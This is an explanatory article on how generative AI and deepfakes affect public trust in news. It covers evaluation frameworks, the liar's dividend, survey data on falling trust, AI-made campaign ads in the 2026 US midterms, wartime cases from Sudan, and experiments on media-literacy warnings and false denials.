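# Generative AI's effects on trust in media and information

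## What the 2023 framework asks evaluators to measure

Generative AI systems are machine-learning models that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Synthetic content is material that such a system made or substantially altered. A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or audio recording that depicts a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Synthetic content can be hard to tell from ordinary content, which raises concerns about trust. If anyone can fabricate a convincing recording, audiences may believe in events that never took place, or they may stop believing recordings. Researchers usually use surveys to study the effect on trust in news, meaning a person's stated willingness to rely on it.

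*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general scheme for evaluating the social effects of generative AI. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Zeerak Talat, then an independent researcher, published it in June 2023 with sixteen co-authors. It drew on two workshops with thirty experts from industry, academia, civil society and government, who sorted possible impacts into categories and then reviewed the existing methods for measuring each one. There was no official standard for such evaluations, and the group wanted to move towards one that developers, outside auditors and policymakers could all use.

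The 2023 framework divides impacts into two groups. The first covers those that evaluators can assess in a base system, meaning a model or component with no predetermined application, before anyone uses it. This group has seven categories: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, privacy, financial cost, environmental cost, and the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content. The second group covers impacts that depend on how people and institutions use the system, so evaluators have to look for them in society. It includes "Trust in Media and Information", under the heading "Trustworthiness and Autonomy". An adjacent entry covers overreliance, the opposite mistake, in which people believe AI output too readily. The same person can make both mistakes, for example by doubting a newspaper but believing a chatbot.

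### The entry on trust

The short entry begins its account of harm with impersonation, spam and disinformation campaigns. It stresses that people are more likely to believe a false claim after seeing it several times, for instance because several people in their network shared it. Solaiman and colleagues list dangerous COVID-19 treatments, incitement to violence and a loss of trust in mainstream news as consequences, but these examples come from research on misinformation in general. They claim that generative AI widens the possibilities for such campaigns and makes it harder for people to know when to trust what they see or hear.

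The framework proposes measuring trust through surveys. Evaluators could ask whether people trust AI systems to give factual answers, and whether they trust the researchers and companies behind those systems, detection tools, or the media overall and the channels that distribute it. They could also ask about one category of information, such as information about democratic institutions. The June 2024 revision recommends repeating surveys over time and across countries, and adds suggestions for text, images, video and audio. Repeated surveys can show whether trust is changing, and comparing countries is useful because a fall in one country may have more to do with its politics than with AI.

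There is also good reason to treat each medium separately. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind report, cites experiments in which people believed synthetic misinformation more readily as video than as text. Yet three quarters of the safety evaluations the team collected, which researchers had applied to generative AI up to October 2023, dealt with text, while four evaluations dealt with audio and none with video.

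Some of the mitigations in the entry are aimed at the audience, such as prompting people to think about accuracy before they share a post, or crowd-sourced fact-checking. Others are technical, chiefly forensic software that looks for signs of AI generation, though the entry warns that detection gets less accurate as AI systems improve and that text watermarks remain brittle. The legal ones include the labelling rules in the EU's AI Act and some US state laws against deepfakes that interfere with elections. The entry also suggests that policymakers and developers ban the uses where false output carries the highest risk.

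The entry on trust gives evaluators a target and a general method, but no standard metric, no baseline for comparison and no threshold at which a decline counts as harm. It therefore falls short of a procedure such as the directed evaluation that Weidinger and colleagues describe, in which evaluators choose a target, turn it into an observable metric, measure it, and judge the result against some standard of what is good enough. One evaluator could ask Brazilians whether they trust most news and another could ask Americans whether they trust AI developers. Both would have followed the entry, but their results could not be compared. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that social impact is not fully quantifiable, and they allow for qualitative evaluation. They also note that researchers do not agree on what misinformation is.

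Oxford University Press published the framework as a chapter, *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2025), in its handbook on the foundations and regulation of generative AI on 18 December 2025. The June 2024 revision carried a note that it was the text to appear in the handbook, so the chapter's entry on trust is probably much the same, though late edits are possible.

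### Two routes to harm

Synthetic content can lead people to believe something false or to disbelieve something true. Weidinger and colleagues describe both effects and argue that evaluators should test for both. The 2023 entry on trust is mostly about belief in falsehoods. It touches on disbelief in the truth only where it mentions people not knowing when to trust their eyes and ears, and it does not use the term "liar's dividend", which most later research on the subject has adopted.

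That term comes from *Deep Fakes*, a paper that the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron posted online in July 2018 and the *California Law Review* published the following year. *Deep Fakes* opens with an example of the more familiar route, in which people believe a fake. Emma González, a student who had survived the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, appeared in a video tearing up a large sheet with a bullseye on it. Someone altered a still from the video so that the sheet became the US Constitution, and the fake went viral. Many people believed it even though it should have been unusually easy to correct, since the original was easy to find, journalists were paying attention and the forgery was poor.

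The liar's dividend is the benefit someone gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fake. Suppose a politician took a bribe and a real video shows it. Before deepfakes, the politician would have had trouble explaining the video away. Once the public knows that video can be forged, the politician can use "that's a deepfake" as a defence. *Deep Fakes* also describes a riskier variant, in which the liar produces a forged recording that seems to contradict the accusation. The plain denial is more interesting because it requires no forgery, only an audience that has heard of forgery. Evaluators therefore cannot measure it by counting the deepfakes in circulation.

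Chesney and Citron argued that the liar's dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. If they are right, a media-literacy campaign that makes people harder to fool with deepfakes also makes them more likely to believe a liar who calls a real recording fake. The 2023 entry lists mitigations but doesn't discuss this trade-off. Chesney and Citron were predicting a possibility, and experimenters later studied whether false denials work.

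Disbelief in genuine material can also do damage even when nobody lies. Chesney and Citron expected news organisations to hold back real footage of disturbing events for fear that it would turn out to be fake. The public would then learn less about those events, or learn about them late.

### Trust, discernment and deserved trust

A fall in trust could come from either route, but it could also be a healthy change. Readers who have learned to ignore fabricated stories may well tell a survey that they trust the news less. Researchers separate these cases by measuring discernment, which is the share of true items a person accepts minus the share of false items they accept.

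A hypothetical reader accepts 80% of the true headlines in a set and 40% of the false ones. Discernment, the difference between the two rates, is 40 points. After a warning about AI fakes, the reader accepts 65% of the true headlines and 25% of the false ones. Both rates have fallen by 15 points, so discernment is still 40. The warning made the reader more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. It would look like a success if evaluators reported only the results for false headlines, and like a failure if they reported only those for true ones.

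Whether this reader is worse off depends on what they normally read. Experiments often show true and false items in equal numbers, but a person who mostly follows established news outlets will meet far more true items than false ones. Under the second condition the warning does real harm:

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True items accepted | 80% | 65% |
| False items accepted | 40% | 25% |
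| Discernment | 40 points | 40 points |
| Correct judgements if half of all items are false | 70% | 70% |
| Correct judgements if 5 in 100 items are false | 79% | 65.5% |

For every hundred items, the reader in the last row wrongly rejects about fourteen more true ones while correctly rejecting less than one additional false one. So a reader can be worse off even when the discernment score is unchanged, and the second route to harm predicts this kind of loss.

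Behaviour is also distinct from attitudes such as trust. Someone can tell a pollster that they distrust the news and still read the same newspaper every morning, or say that they trust it and never read it. Surveys of trust measure the attitude, and don't show what people read, share or act on unless researchers measure that too.

Evaluators also have to consider whether a source deserves trust. If a news site starts filling its pages with unchecked AI text, its readers ought to trust it less, and an evaluator who treats every decline in trust as damage will mistake their good judgement for harm. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the same problem in scientific publishing. It concludes that to find out whether fabricated papers are eroding trust in science,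 a researcher would have to track how reliable papers are, for example through rejection and retraction rates, and separately track what people think of them. Only the two measures together could show whether opinion was following quality.

### Why the measurement has to wait, and what it needs

Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind sort evaluations into three layers. For misinformation, evaluators at the capability layer check whether a model produces false or believable output. At the human interaction layer, they check whether that output deceives or persuades the people who see it. The third layer, systemic impact, includes public trust in media. Laboratories can do part of this testing before release. Researchers can also anticipate a loss of trust, but Weidinger and colleagues write that it can "only be empirically measured" once the system is in use in society.

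Generative AI's effects on trust take time to appear, since a technology needs users before it can change public attitudes. An effect too small to notice in one person's encounter with a fake may show up across a population, while one that looks large in a small trial may vanish once everyone has adjusted. The outcome also depends on things outside the model, such as whether a country has fact-checkers and institutions that people turn to for authoritative information. Weidinger and colleagues suggest analysing shifts in trust across whole populations, as researchers had already done for social media.

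The 2023 framework acknowledges that waiting for evidence until after deployment has drawbacks. Such evidence comes too late to guide the release that caused the harm. It is also mostly observational, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Researchers can sometimes compare two groups when a policy change gives one of them earlier access to a technology, but this takes luck and strong assumptions.

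The 2023 framework also leaves trust outside most of the checks that developers and auditors carry out. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which had Solaiman and Talat among its advisors, used the framework to audit 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 sources that appeared afterwards. It scored the seven base-system categories and excluded the society-level ones because they depend on deployment. This was reasonable for an audit of general-purpose models, but a developer could have scored perfectly on every category it covered without measuring trust in media.

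The harder problem is that evaluators lack earlier measurements to compare against. Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. A little over a fifth included concerns about declining trust in institutions. Only nine were presented as measuring any impact. These were one-off studies of narrow topics, such as whether people could tell AI content from human content, and none could show that a society had changed.

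According to the 2023 Carnegie framework, showing that generative AI has changed trust in media requires a baseline from before the technology spread, covering both how many people trusted the media and why. Long-running surveys may show how many did, but records of their reasons are much rarer. If trust in news fell by five points over four years that included a bitter election, a newspaper scandal and a surge in synthetic video, researchers would have no good way to divide the drop among those causes without a record of why people distrusted the news at the start. They would also need a reliable way to tell which content was synthetic, which they lack for most of what circulates online.

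Lai and colleagues think measurement is more likely to succeed in smaller systems that keep records. Their most useful example is the courts, where their proposal comes close to measuring the liar's dividend directly. Long before generative AI, defendants were claiming that evidence against them was fabricated. Researchers could compare how often that argument led to an acquittal before and after the technology arrived.

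## What surveys, election counts and a wartime case show

The Digital News Report, an annual survey by the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, can supply part of the missing baseline. The institute has measured trust in news since 2015. For the 2026 edition, it surveyed 97,520 people online in 48 markets, mostly countries, with about 2,000 people in each.

### Trust in news in 2026

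According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 37% of respondents trust the news most of the time, down from 40% in the previous three years and the lowest figure since 2015. Trust fell significantly in 29 of the 48 markets, and by five percentage points or more in 19 of them. In the United States it fell five points to 25%, and it was 15% among people on the political right.

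Concern about fake news online rose by four points to 62%, and Brazil was the only market where it fell. It rose by at least four points in every Western European market, and by nine in Belgium. The Reuters Institute links the European rise to worries about deepfakes and "AI slop" (low-quality synthetic content produced in bulk), but also to politically motivated misinformation and the wider social effects of online platforms. Someone worried about fake news may be thinking of any of these.

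In the five countries where overall trust in news fell the most, trust in each individual news brand changed much less. This makes sense if people asked about news in general think of all the news they come across, including posts from strangers, while people asked about a brand think of an outlet they know. A reader could then keep trusting a particular newspaper while deciding that news in general has become less reliable.

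### What else could explain the fall

A national average can't show whether the people who saw more synthetic content lost more trust. Falling trust also has many other possible causes. The Reuters Institute notes that the countries with the largest falls, such as the Philippines, Thailand, Peru and Poland, had political instability, divisive elections and increasingly fragmented media. Politicians have attacked journalists directly in many places, and trust in governments and other institutions has also been falling.

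The timing doesn't fit a simple AI explanation either. Trust in news stayed at 40% from 2023 to 2025, while AI use grew quickly. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that the share of people using generative AI to get information in a given week rose from 11% in 2024 to 24% in 2025 and 38% in 2026. An effect could have built up slowly and appeared only in 2026, but a war scare or a bad election could also cause a sudden fall. In the United States, trust fell five points in a year when the use of chatbots for news didn't grow. A shift to chatbots for news therefore can't explain that drop, although synthetic content that Americans saw elsewhere could have contributed.

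Overall trust can also fall when people move to less trusted news sources, even if nobody changes their mind about any source. In 2026, for the first time, more people got news from social media and video networks (54%) than from television (52%) or from news organisations' own websites and apps (51%). People trust news on social media much less. Only 22% trust it, and 20% trust answers from AI chatbots.

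Average trust in news can fall without any source losing trust, if people get more of their news from less trusted sources. Suppose, hypothetically, that 45% of people trust news from established outlets, 25% trust news on social media, and three quarters of the news people consume comes from established outlets. Average trust is then 0.75 × 45 + 0.25 × 25 = 40%. If the established outlets' share later drops to 60% and trust in each kind of source stays the same, the average falls to 0.60 × 45 + 0.40 × 25 = 37%.

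The numbers in the example were chosen to match the real fall in trust, but the real shift in sources was slower. With a 20-point trust gap between the two kinds of source, each point of news consumption that moves to the less trusted kind lowers average trust by 0.2 points, so a three-point fall needs a 15-point shift. The share of people who call social media and video networks their main source of news rose from 22% to 30%, but this took five years. At the trust levels in the example, that rise would have lowered average trust by about 1.6 points over the whole period, while the actual three-point fall came in a single year. In the 19 markets where trust fell by five points or more, at least a quarter of all news consumption would have had to move within a year. The change in sources therefore probably explains a small part of the 2026 decline, though it could matter more over a decade.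 The Reuters Institute, which offers the shift in sources as an explanation, says only that it accounts for part of the decline.

AI could also have contributed to the shift. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% across the 48 markets. Few people trust chatbot answers, so this increase lowers average trust slightly, even without deepfakes. Synthetic content may also be making social media feeds less trustworthy, which would widen the trust gap between sources.

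### Trust in AI answers

Most people who use AI for information trust what it tells them. Felix Simon, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen and Richard Fletcher surveyed people in nine countries for the Reuters Institute's Generative AI and News Report 2026. The level of trust hardly depended on the purpose: 75% of people who asked AI factual questions trusted the answers, as did 76% of people seeking advice and 72% of people looking for news.

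In one Reuters Institute survey, 72% trust AI for news, while in the other, 20% trust chatbot answers. The figures differ mainly because the 20% is a share of all respondents, while the 72% is a share of only those who had used AI for news. That group is small, at 9% of people in the six countries the researchers have followed since 2024. People who distrust chatbots are less likely to ask them about the news, so the users are largely people who were already willing to rely on them. Simon adds that many people hold no clear view on whether AI output is trustworthy.

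Asked why they use AI, 64% chose getting a faster and easier answer, and only 21% said that it gave them more reliable information than other sources. A rise in use is therefore weak evidence of a rise in trust. The surveys also don't measure whether the answers were correct, so the 72% could reflect either good judgement or overreliance, which Solaiman and colleagues treat in a separate entry.

Simon reports that audiences still don't want AI making their news, even as they get used to it elsewhere. In the week before the survey, 57% had seen or used AI-generated answers in a search engine, while 24% remembered seeing a label saying that content was made with AI. The second figure depends on how much AI content people came across, how much of it was labelled and whether they noticed the labels, so it can't be used to estimate any one of these.

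### Counting AI in elections

Election campaigns leave records that opinion surveys don't, because researchers can track the advertising that broadcasters and platforms sell. AI did not define the 2024 US election campaign, although many people had expected a wave of synthetic deception (Tuquero, 2024). In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received an automated phone call in a voice that resembled President Joe Biden's. *‘Not the AI election’*, Tuquero's article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in such calls within days and that sixteen states passed laws on AI.

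Findings on paid advertising in 2024 were similar. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University that tracks political ads, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in that election cycle. The figure excludes phone calls like the one in New Hampshire and anything people posted for free.

The 2026 midterms were very different. The first count, published on 28 May in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), found 33 AI ads and at least $19.7 million spent on them. On 4 September, the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) raised the count to 164 ads and just under $80 million. By 11 October, the project had found 220 ads and more than $137 million in spending, according to Rogelberg's *Fortune* article *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). After the election,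 Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave a total of $187 million, citing the journalism institute Poynter.

In the October count, Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that the ads had run in 34 states and that only 27% of them carried a notice that they used AI. No federal law requires such a notice, though 30 states require some form of one.

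The researchers found the ads by following news reports about AI ads, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer, and watching for AI visuals in the ads they were already tracking. Their staff flagged likely cases and the team confirmed them. The spending figures are estimates from AdImpact, which monitors advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project says the result is an undercount because an advertiser can use AI without leaving any visible sign.

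An ad with a disclaimer is easier to find than one without, so the true share of AI ads with a disclaimer may well be lower than 27%. Some of the growth may also come from a wider search, since the May release mentions looking for deepfakes and the September release also mentions other AI visuals. The group called its AI count a new line of analysis in May 2026, so the comparison with 2024 may be less exact than it looks. Still, a rise from under $50,000 to well over $100 million is far too large for a change of method to explain.

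The total includes ads in which AI only replaced stock footage of a handshake, so it is not a count of deepfakes. The ads that Wesleyan had identified by mid-October come to less than 1.5% of all campaign advertising, which AdImpact estimates at more than $10 billion (cited in Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*).

More importantly, the counts measure what campaigns paid to broadcast, not whether viewers believed the ads or trusted other political material less afterwards. In one of the best-known examples, from the Senate race in Texas, Republican Ken Paxton's campaign ran an ad with a synthetic version of the Democrat, James Talarico. The synthetic Talarico appears to rewrite the Book of Genesis and draws on a Bible in crayon. Dale Leal writes that the words came from Talarico's past remarks and that a notice about AI appears twenty seconds in.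 The ad adds the same amount to the spending total whether viewers take the scene as real, recognise it as AI but still come away with a worse opinion of Talarico, or start to doubt genuine clips of both candidates.

Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to give up and believe nothing. This is the second route to harm that Chesney and Citron described, but Ridout was warning of it and had not measured it. Greenwood reports that in a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to show an opponent saying something they never said. Voters can hold that view of how campaigns should behave whether or not such ads have ever changed what they believe.

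Election results don't establish whether AI-generated ads sway voters. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) counts Talarico among the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms, and Talarico won the seat. The ads may have failed, or they may have reduced Talarico's vote without changing the outcome. Comparing states with many AI ads to states with few would also make the ads' effect hard to isolate, because campaigns spend the most where races are close and voters already hear a lot of hostile advertising.

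### Genuine recordings that people call fake

In March 2026, many people claimed that genuine wartime videos of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, were AI-generated. A detection tool and Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, also wrongly classified the videos as AI-generated.

The episode involved doubt about real footage, but it wasn't strictly a liar's dividend. Netanyahu was not trying to disown the videos, and viewers who thought they were fake were mistaken rather than lying. The term would fit better if someone had knowingly spread the false claim to damage Netanyahu. Researchers who look only for politicians denying their own recordings will miss cases like this one, where the doubt begins with the audience.

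*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) found that AI-generated disinformation was still fairly rare in Sudanese social media feeds, while suspicion of AI was common. Sudan's civil war began in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread the claim that Hemedti was dead and that any footage of him alive was fake. Some said it showed a twin or a humanoid robot, and others said AI had generated it. Deepfake detection contradicted the claim, but well-known politicians repeated it.

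Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, surveyed people about the rumour. Of the 378 who had seen a video of Hemedti after his supposed death, 52.6% believed it was real. The other 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure. Not all of that doubt was about AI, since other theories were circulating. Many people also had reasons to want the rumour to be true. Mohamed suggests that some saw Hemedti's death as a deserved punishment and others hoped it would end the war. AI gave them a way to dismiss evidence they didn't like, though they might have found another without it.

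A case closer to the liar's dividend came in the summer of 2023, when a recording leaked of the politician Mubarak Ardol discussing the 2018 revolution and its leaders with two others. Ardol claimed on X that AI had produced it. He argued that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, "even those who are deceased", an apparent reference to the Hemedti rumour. Investigations showed that the recording was genuine.

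Mohamed collected 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's statement and sorted them by whether the commenter trusted it. 1.9% did, and 91.4% did not. The most common reason was that the recording, with its inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices, was too complicated for AI to have made. Others brought up Ardol's reputation, and a few said Ardol wasn't important enough to fake. The denial failed among these commenters, but their main reason depends on the limits of AI in 2023. A politician who makes the same excuse after voice generation has improved may be believed more often.

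The study also looked at a real deepfake. In March 2024 Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, shared a recording in which the head of Sudan's army, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, appeared to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Beam Reports found that it was AI-generated. Of 106 popular comments on the post, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% expressed trust. The 82.1% overstates how many commenters recognized the recording as fake, because Mohamed's distrust label covered doubts about either the recording or the story told about it. Some of the commenters counted as distrustful accepted the recording as real but objected to the caption, or argued that the orders made military sense. Only about a tenth of the reasons Mohamed recorded concerned AI, while more than a third concerned distrust of Gould as a source.

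Commenters correctly rejected both the deepfake and the false denial. But the evidence comes from only two posts, and only from popular comments by people who chose to comment on X, so it is hard to tell good judgement from general suspicion. An audience that disbelieved everything would have produced much the same figures.

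## What experiments show about warnings, fakes and false denials

Experiments can separate good judgement from general suspicion because researchers know which items are genuine. Researchers also decide at random who sees a warning, a fake or a false denial, so differences between groups are unlikely to come from an election or from the kind of person who comments online. But most experiments last a few minutes and take place inside a survey. One large experiment on AI and trust in news partly avoided these limits by following real newspaper readers for months.

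### A picture quiz at a German newspaper

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a Munich daily and Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper, invited readers by email or website pop-up to take a short quiz. Each of the 17,199 readers who took part was randomly given one of two versions. In the first, readers saw three pairs of pictures and had to identify the AI-generated ones. In the second, they saw similar pictures, all real, and had to name the countries shown. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) first reported the results, and a July 2026 paper with the same title (Campante and colleagues, 2026) presented them in more detail. Felix Hagemeister, one of the four authors, works for the newspaper.

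Readers answered 28% of the AI questions correctly, compared with 88% of the geography questions. Each AI question had four possible answers (left, right, both or none), so random guessing would have scored 25%.

The AI quiz raised readers' worry about disinformation by 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 6, or about 0.3 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. Worry had little room to rise because the geography group already averaged about 5.5.

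The AI quiz also lowered trust in all six outlets and platforms in the survey, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. The fall is 0.1 SD in the 2025 paper and 0.05 SD in the 2026 slides, probably because the two figures describe different measures. In the slides' detailed results, an index combining the six answers fell by about 0.09 SD, while trust in single outlets fell by 0.04 to 0.07 SD. An average of several answers varies less from person to person than any one answer does, so a similar fall in points is larger when measured in SDs. Both figures are small. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by 0.019 points from 2.91 out of 3, equivalent to about one reader in fifty lowering their answer by a point.

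Yet these readers used the newspaper more. Over the next three days, the AI group's daily visits to its website rose by 2.5% relative to the geography group. The extra visits went to political and economic news rather than sport, and the effect faded after about five days. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. Among the roughly 6,000 people whose accounts the researchers could follow, about 3% of the AI group had cancelled after five months, compared with about 4% of the geography group. The measured difference was 1.1 percentage points, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2 points.

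Campante (2025) registered the plan for the experiment, titled *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*, before it began. The plan listed trust, browsing and subscriptions as main outcomes, so the researchers did not choose them after seeing the results. A survey alone would have shown a small loss of trust but not the gain in loyalty. Asking readers how much they would pay for news would not have revealed the gain either, because the AI quiz had no measurable effect on their answers.

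### Why readers might trust a newspaper less and use it more

Campante and colleagues explain the result with a simple economic model. Readers want accurate information, and each outlet gives them a noisy signal of the truth. The higher the signal's variance, the less they want the outlet. Generative AI raises the variance of an ordinary outlet's signal by Δ. A trustworthy outlet can check material before publishing it, so its variance rises by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1. Its content still becomes less reliable, but by a smaller amount than an ordinary outlet's.

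A hypothetical reader gets news from a newspaper whose errors have a variance of 1 and a social media feed whose errors have a variance of 4. The reader weights each source by its accuracy (one divided by the variance), so the newspaper gets 80% of the weight. AI fakes then add 4 to the feed's variance but only 0.4 to the newspaper's, because the newspaper keeps most of them out. The newspaper is less accurate than before, but its share of the weight rises to 85% because the feed's accuracy fell by more. If the newspaper couldn't keep any fakes out and its variance also rose by 4, its share would drop to 62%.

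The model therefore predicts a gain only for outlets that are good enough at checking. The experiment didn't test that condition, because it involved one well-respected newspaper and no weaker outlet for comparison. It also can't rule out the simpler explanation that readers saw the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s quiz as a sign that the newspaper takes fakes seriously, and rewarded it for that.

Some evidence suggests that the experience of failing mattered. Concern rose more than three times as much among readers who found the questions hard as among those who didn't, and almost all the extra visits came from those who found them hard. People who found the quiz hard may differ from others in many ways, but in the geography group, those who struggled behaved no differently from those who didn't.

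The main limitation is that subscribers made up 94% of the sample, and they trusted the newspaper almost as much as the scale allowed. Someone who distrusts all news might respond to the same quiz by reading less, because they have no trusted outlet to turn to.

A follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no difference between the groups in concern about misinformation or in trust. Campante and colleagues describe this as a different sample, so it doesn't show how the original readers' opinions changed. Among the people it covered, the survey was large enough to rule out a lasting rise in concern close to 0.3 SD, but not a lasting fall in trust of the original size for outlets other than the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

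### Whether AI-literacy lessons help

The newspaper's quiz showed readers that they were bad at spotting AI images but didn't teach them to do better. Warnings in the press often work the same way, and an experiment on 897 Canadians in November 2023 suggests that they can spread doubt. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed one group a two-minute video about how people can use AI tools to make a false news story, with a fake picture of Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. All participants then judged whether the events in four genuine news items and four AI-generated fakes had really happened.

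People who had seen the video were roughly four percentage points more likely to call an item fake, and the effect was about the same for real and fake news. They were no better at telling the two apart, so the added suspicion would do more harm than good where most news is true.

The evidence for this shift is fairly weak. The analysis behind it treats each person's eight answers as if they came from eight different people, which makes chance differences look more meaningful than they are. When Tulin and colleagues calculated one suspicion score per person, the groups didn't differ significantly. A third group watched a video about making art with AI, and its answers fell between those of the other two groups, without differing clearly from either. So it is also unclear whether the talk of disinformation mattered or whether any reminder of what AI can do would have had a similar effect.

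Teaching people what to look for seems to work better. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans:

- written tips on common errors in AI images, such as inconsistent lighting
- the same tips with example pictures
- a game about finding the errors
- practice at telling real images from fake ones, with feedback but no tips
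- an explanation of how AI generates images

Participants then judged 15 images. The lessons improved recognition of AI-generated images by up to 13 percentage points without making people more suspicious of real ones. Geissler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which tips helped people spot fakes but also led them to reject more real images.

Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, compared warnings with practical tips in one American experiment and found that tips improved detection of deepfakes. Together, these studies give some reason to think that a lesson's content determines whether it improves discernment or just lowers belief. But even a good lesson helps only modestly where fakes are rare. If 5 in 100 images are fake, catching 13% more of them adds less than one correct judgement per 100. Tips about visible errors may also stop working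 as image generators make fewer of them.

The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* team has since also tested teaching, in a trial with about 150,000 subscribers that began in late September 2025, according to the registry entry *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025). One third received an article and quiz on how to spot deepfake videos, one third received a link to an ordinary article, and one third received no email. The entry lists the trial as completed, but neither it nor the July 2026 slides include its results. The planned outcomes are browsing and subscriptions, so the trial may show whether lessons are good for a newspaper's business, but not whether they improve discernment.

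### Deepfakes compared with simpler fakes

Early experiments gave little evidence that deepfake video is unusually deceptive. In autumn 2020, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger ran two experiments with 5,724 Americans. In the first, they placed an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren in a simulated Facebook feed. It deceived 42% of those who saw it as a deepfake video, 44% of those who heard it as audio and 42% of those who read it as text, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis.

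In the second experiment, people tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips and often rejected genuine clips that were awkward for their own party. Half of Republicans believed a real recording of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president, compared with 20% of Democrats. Party loyalty affected judgements of real clips more than judgements of deepfakes.

Video generation has improved a great deal since 2020, so the equal deception rates may no longer hold. *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) addresses the more lasting question of whether people have to find a fake credible for it to affect them. In spring 2023, 802 Austrians each saw one of four posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One post had a real video with an accurate caption. The other three had captions claiming that she welcomed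 only Christian refugees from Ukraine, paired with the same real video, a "cheapfake" (a video altered with ordinary editing tools), or a deepfake in which she appeared to favour Christian refugees.

People found the deepfake the least credible of the four, about a point below the real video on a seven-point scale. Its quality may explain this, as the researchers used a phone app for the lip movements and a human impressionist for the voice. The deepfake still affected what people believed. Agreement that von der Leyen favoured Christian refugees averaged 3.5 out of 7 after the real video, 4.0 after the deepfake and 4.3 after the cheapfake. The last two figures weren't significantly different, so the more advanced technique had no clear advantage in spreading the false belief. Only the deepfake significantly worsened people's opinion of von der Leyen's integrity compared with the real video.

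*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a newer study with a similar result, in which fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. Evaluators who ask only whether people find a fake believable will therefore miss some of its effects.

### Whether false denials work

The main evidence on the liar's dividend comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. The experiments used real scandals, each involving offensive or embarrassing remarks by one of four former politicians, two from each party. Participants read about the remarks or, in two of the experiments, watched them on video. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation or the video as a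 deepfake.

The researchers tested two kinds of denial. In the first, the politician appealed to general uncertainty, saying that "you can't know what's true these days". In the second, the politician blamed political enemies. EGAP's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* quotes this denial as "my opponents would say anything to hurt me".

Both kinds of denial worked against written reports. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. Across the four experiments that compared denials with silence, the first kind of denial raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. Even people from the opposing party became more favourable, although most still opposed the politician.

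Denials of video evidence did not significantly raise support in three of four tests. In the fourth, conducted in November 2022, a denial that blamed enemies raised support by 0.14 SD. By then, 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in early 2021. This fits Chesney and Citron's prediction that the liar's dividend grows as the public learns about deepfakes, but the later experiment also took place just after the midterm elections and used a different survey panel, which might explain the difference.

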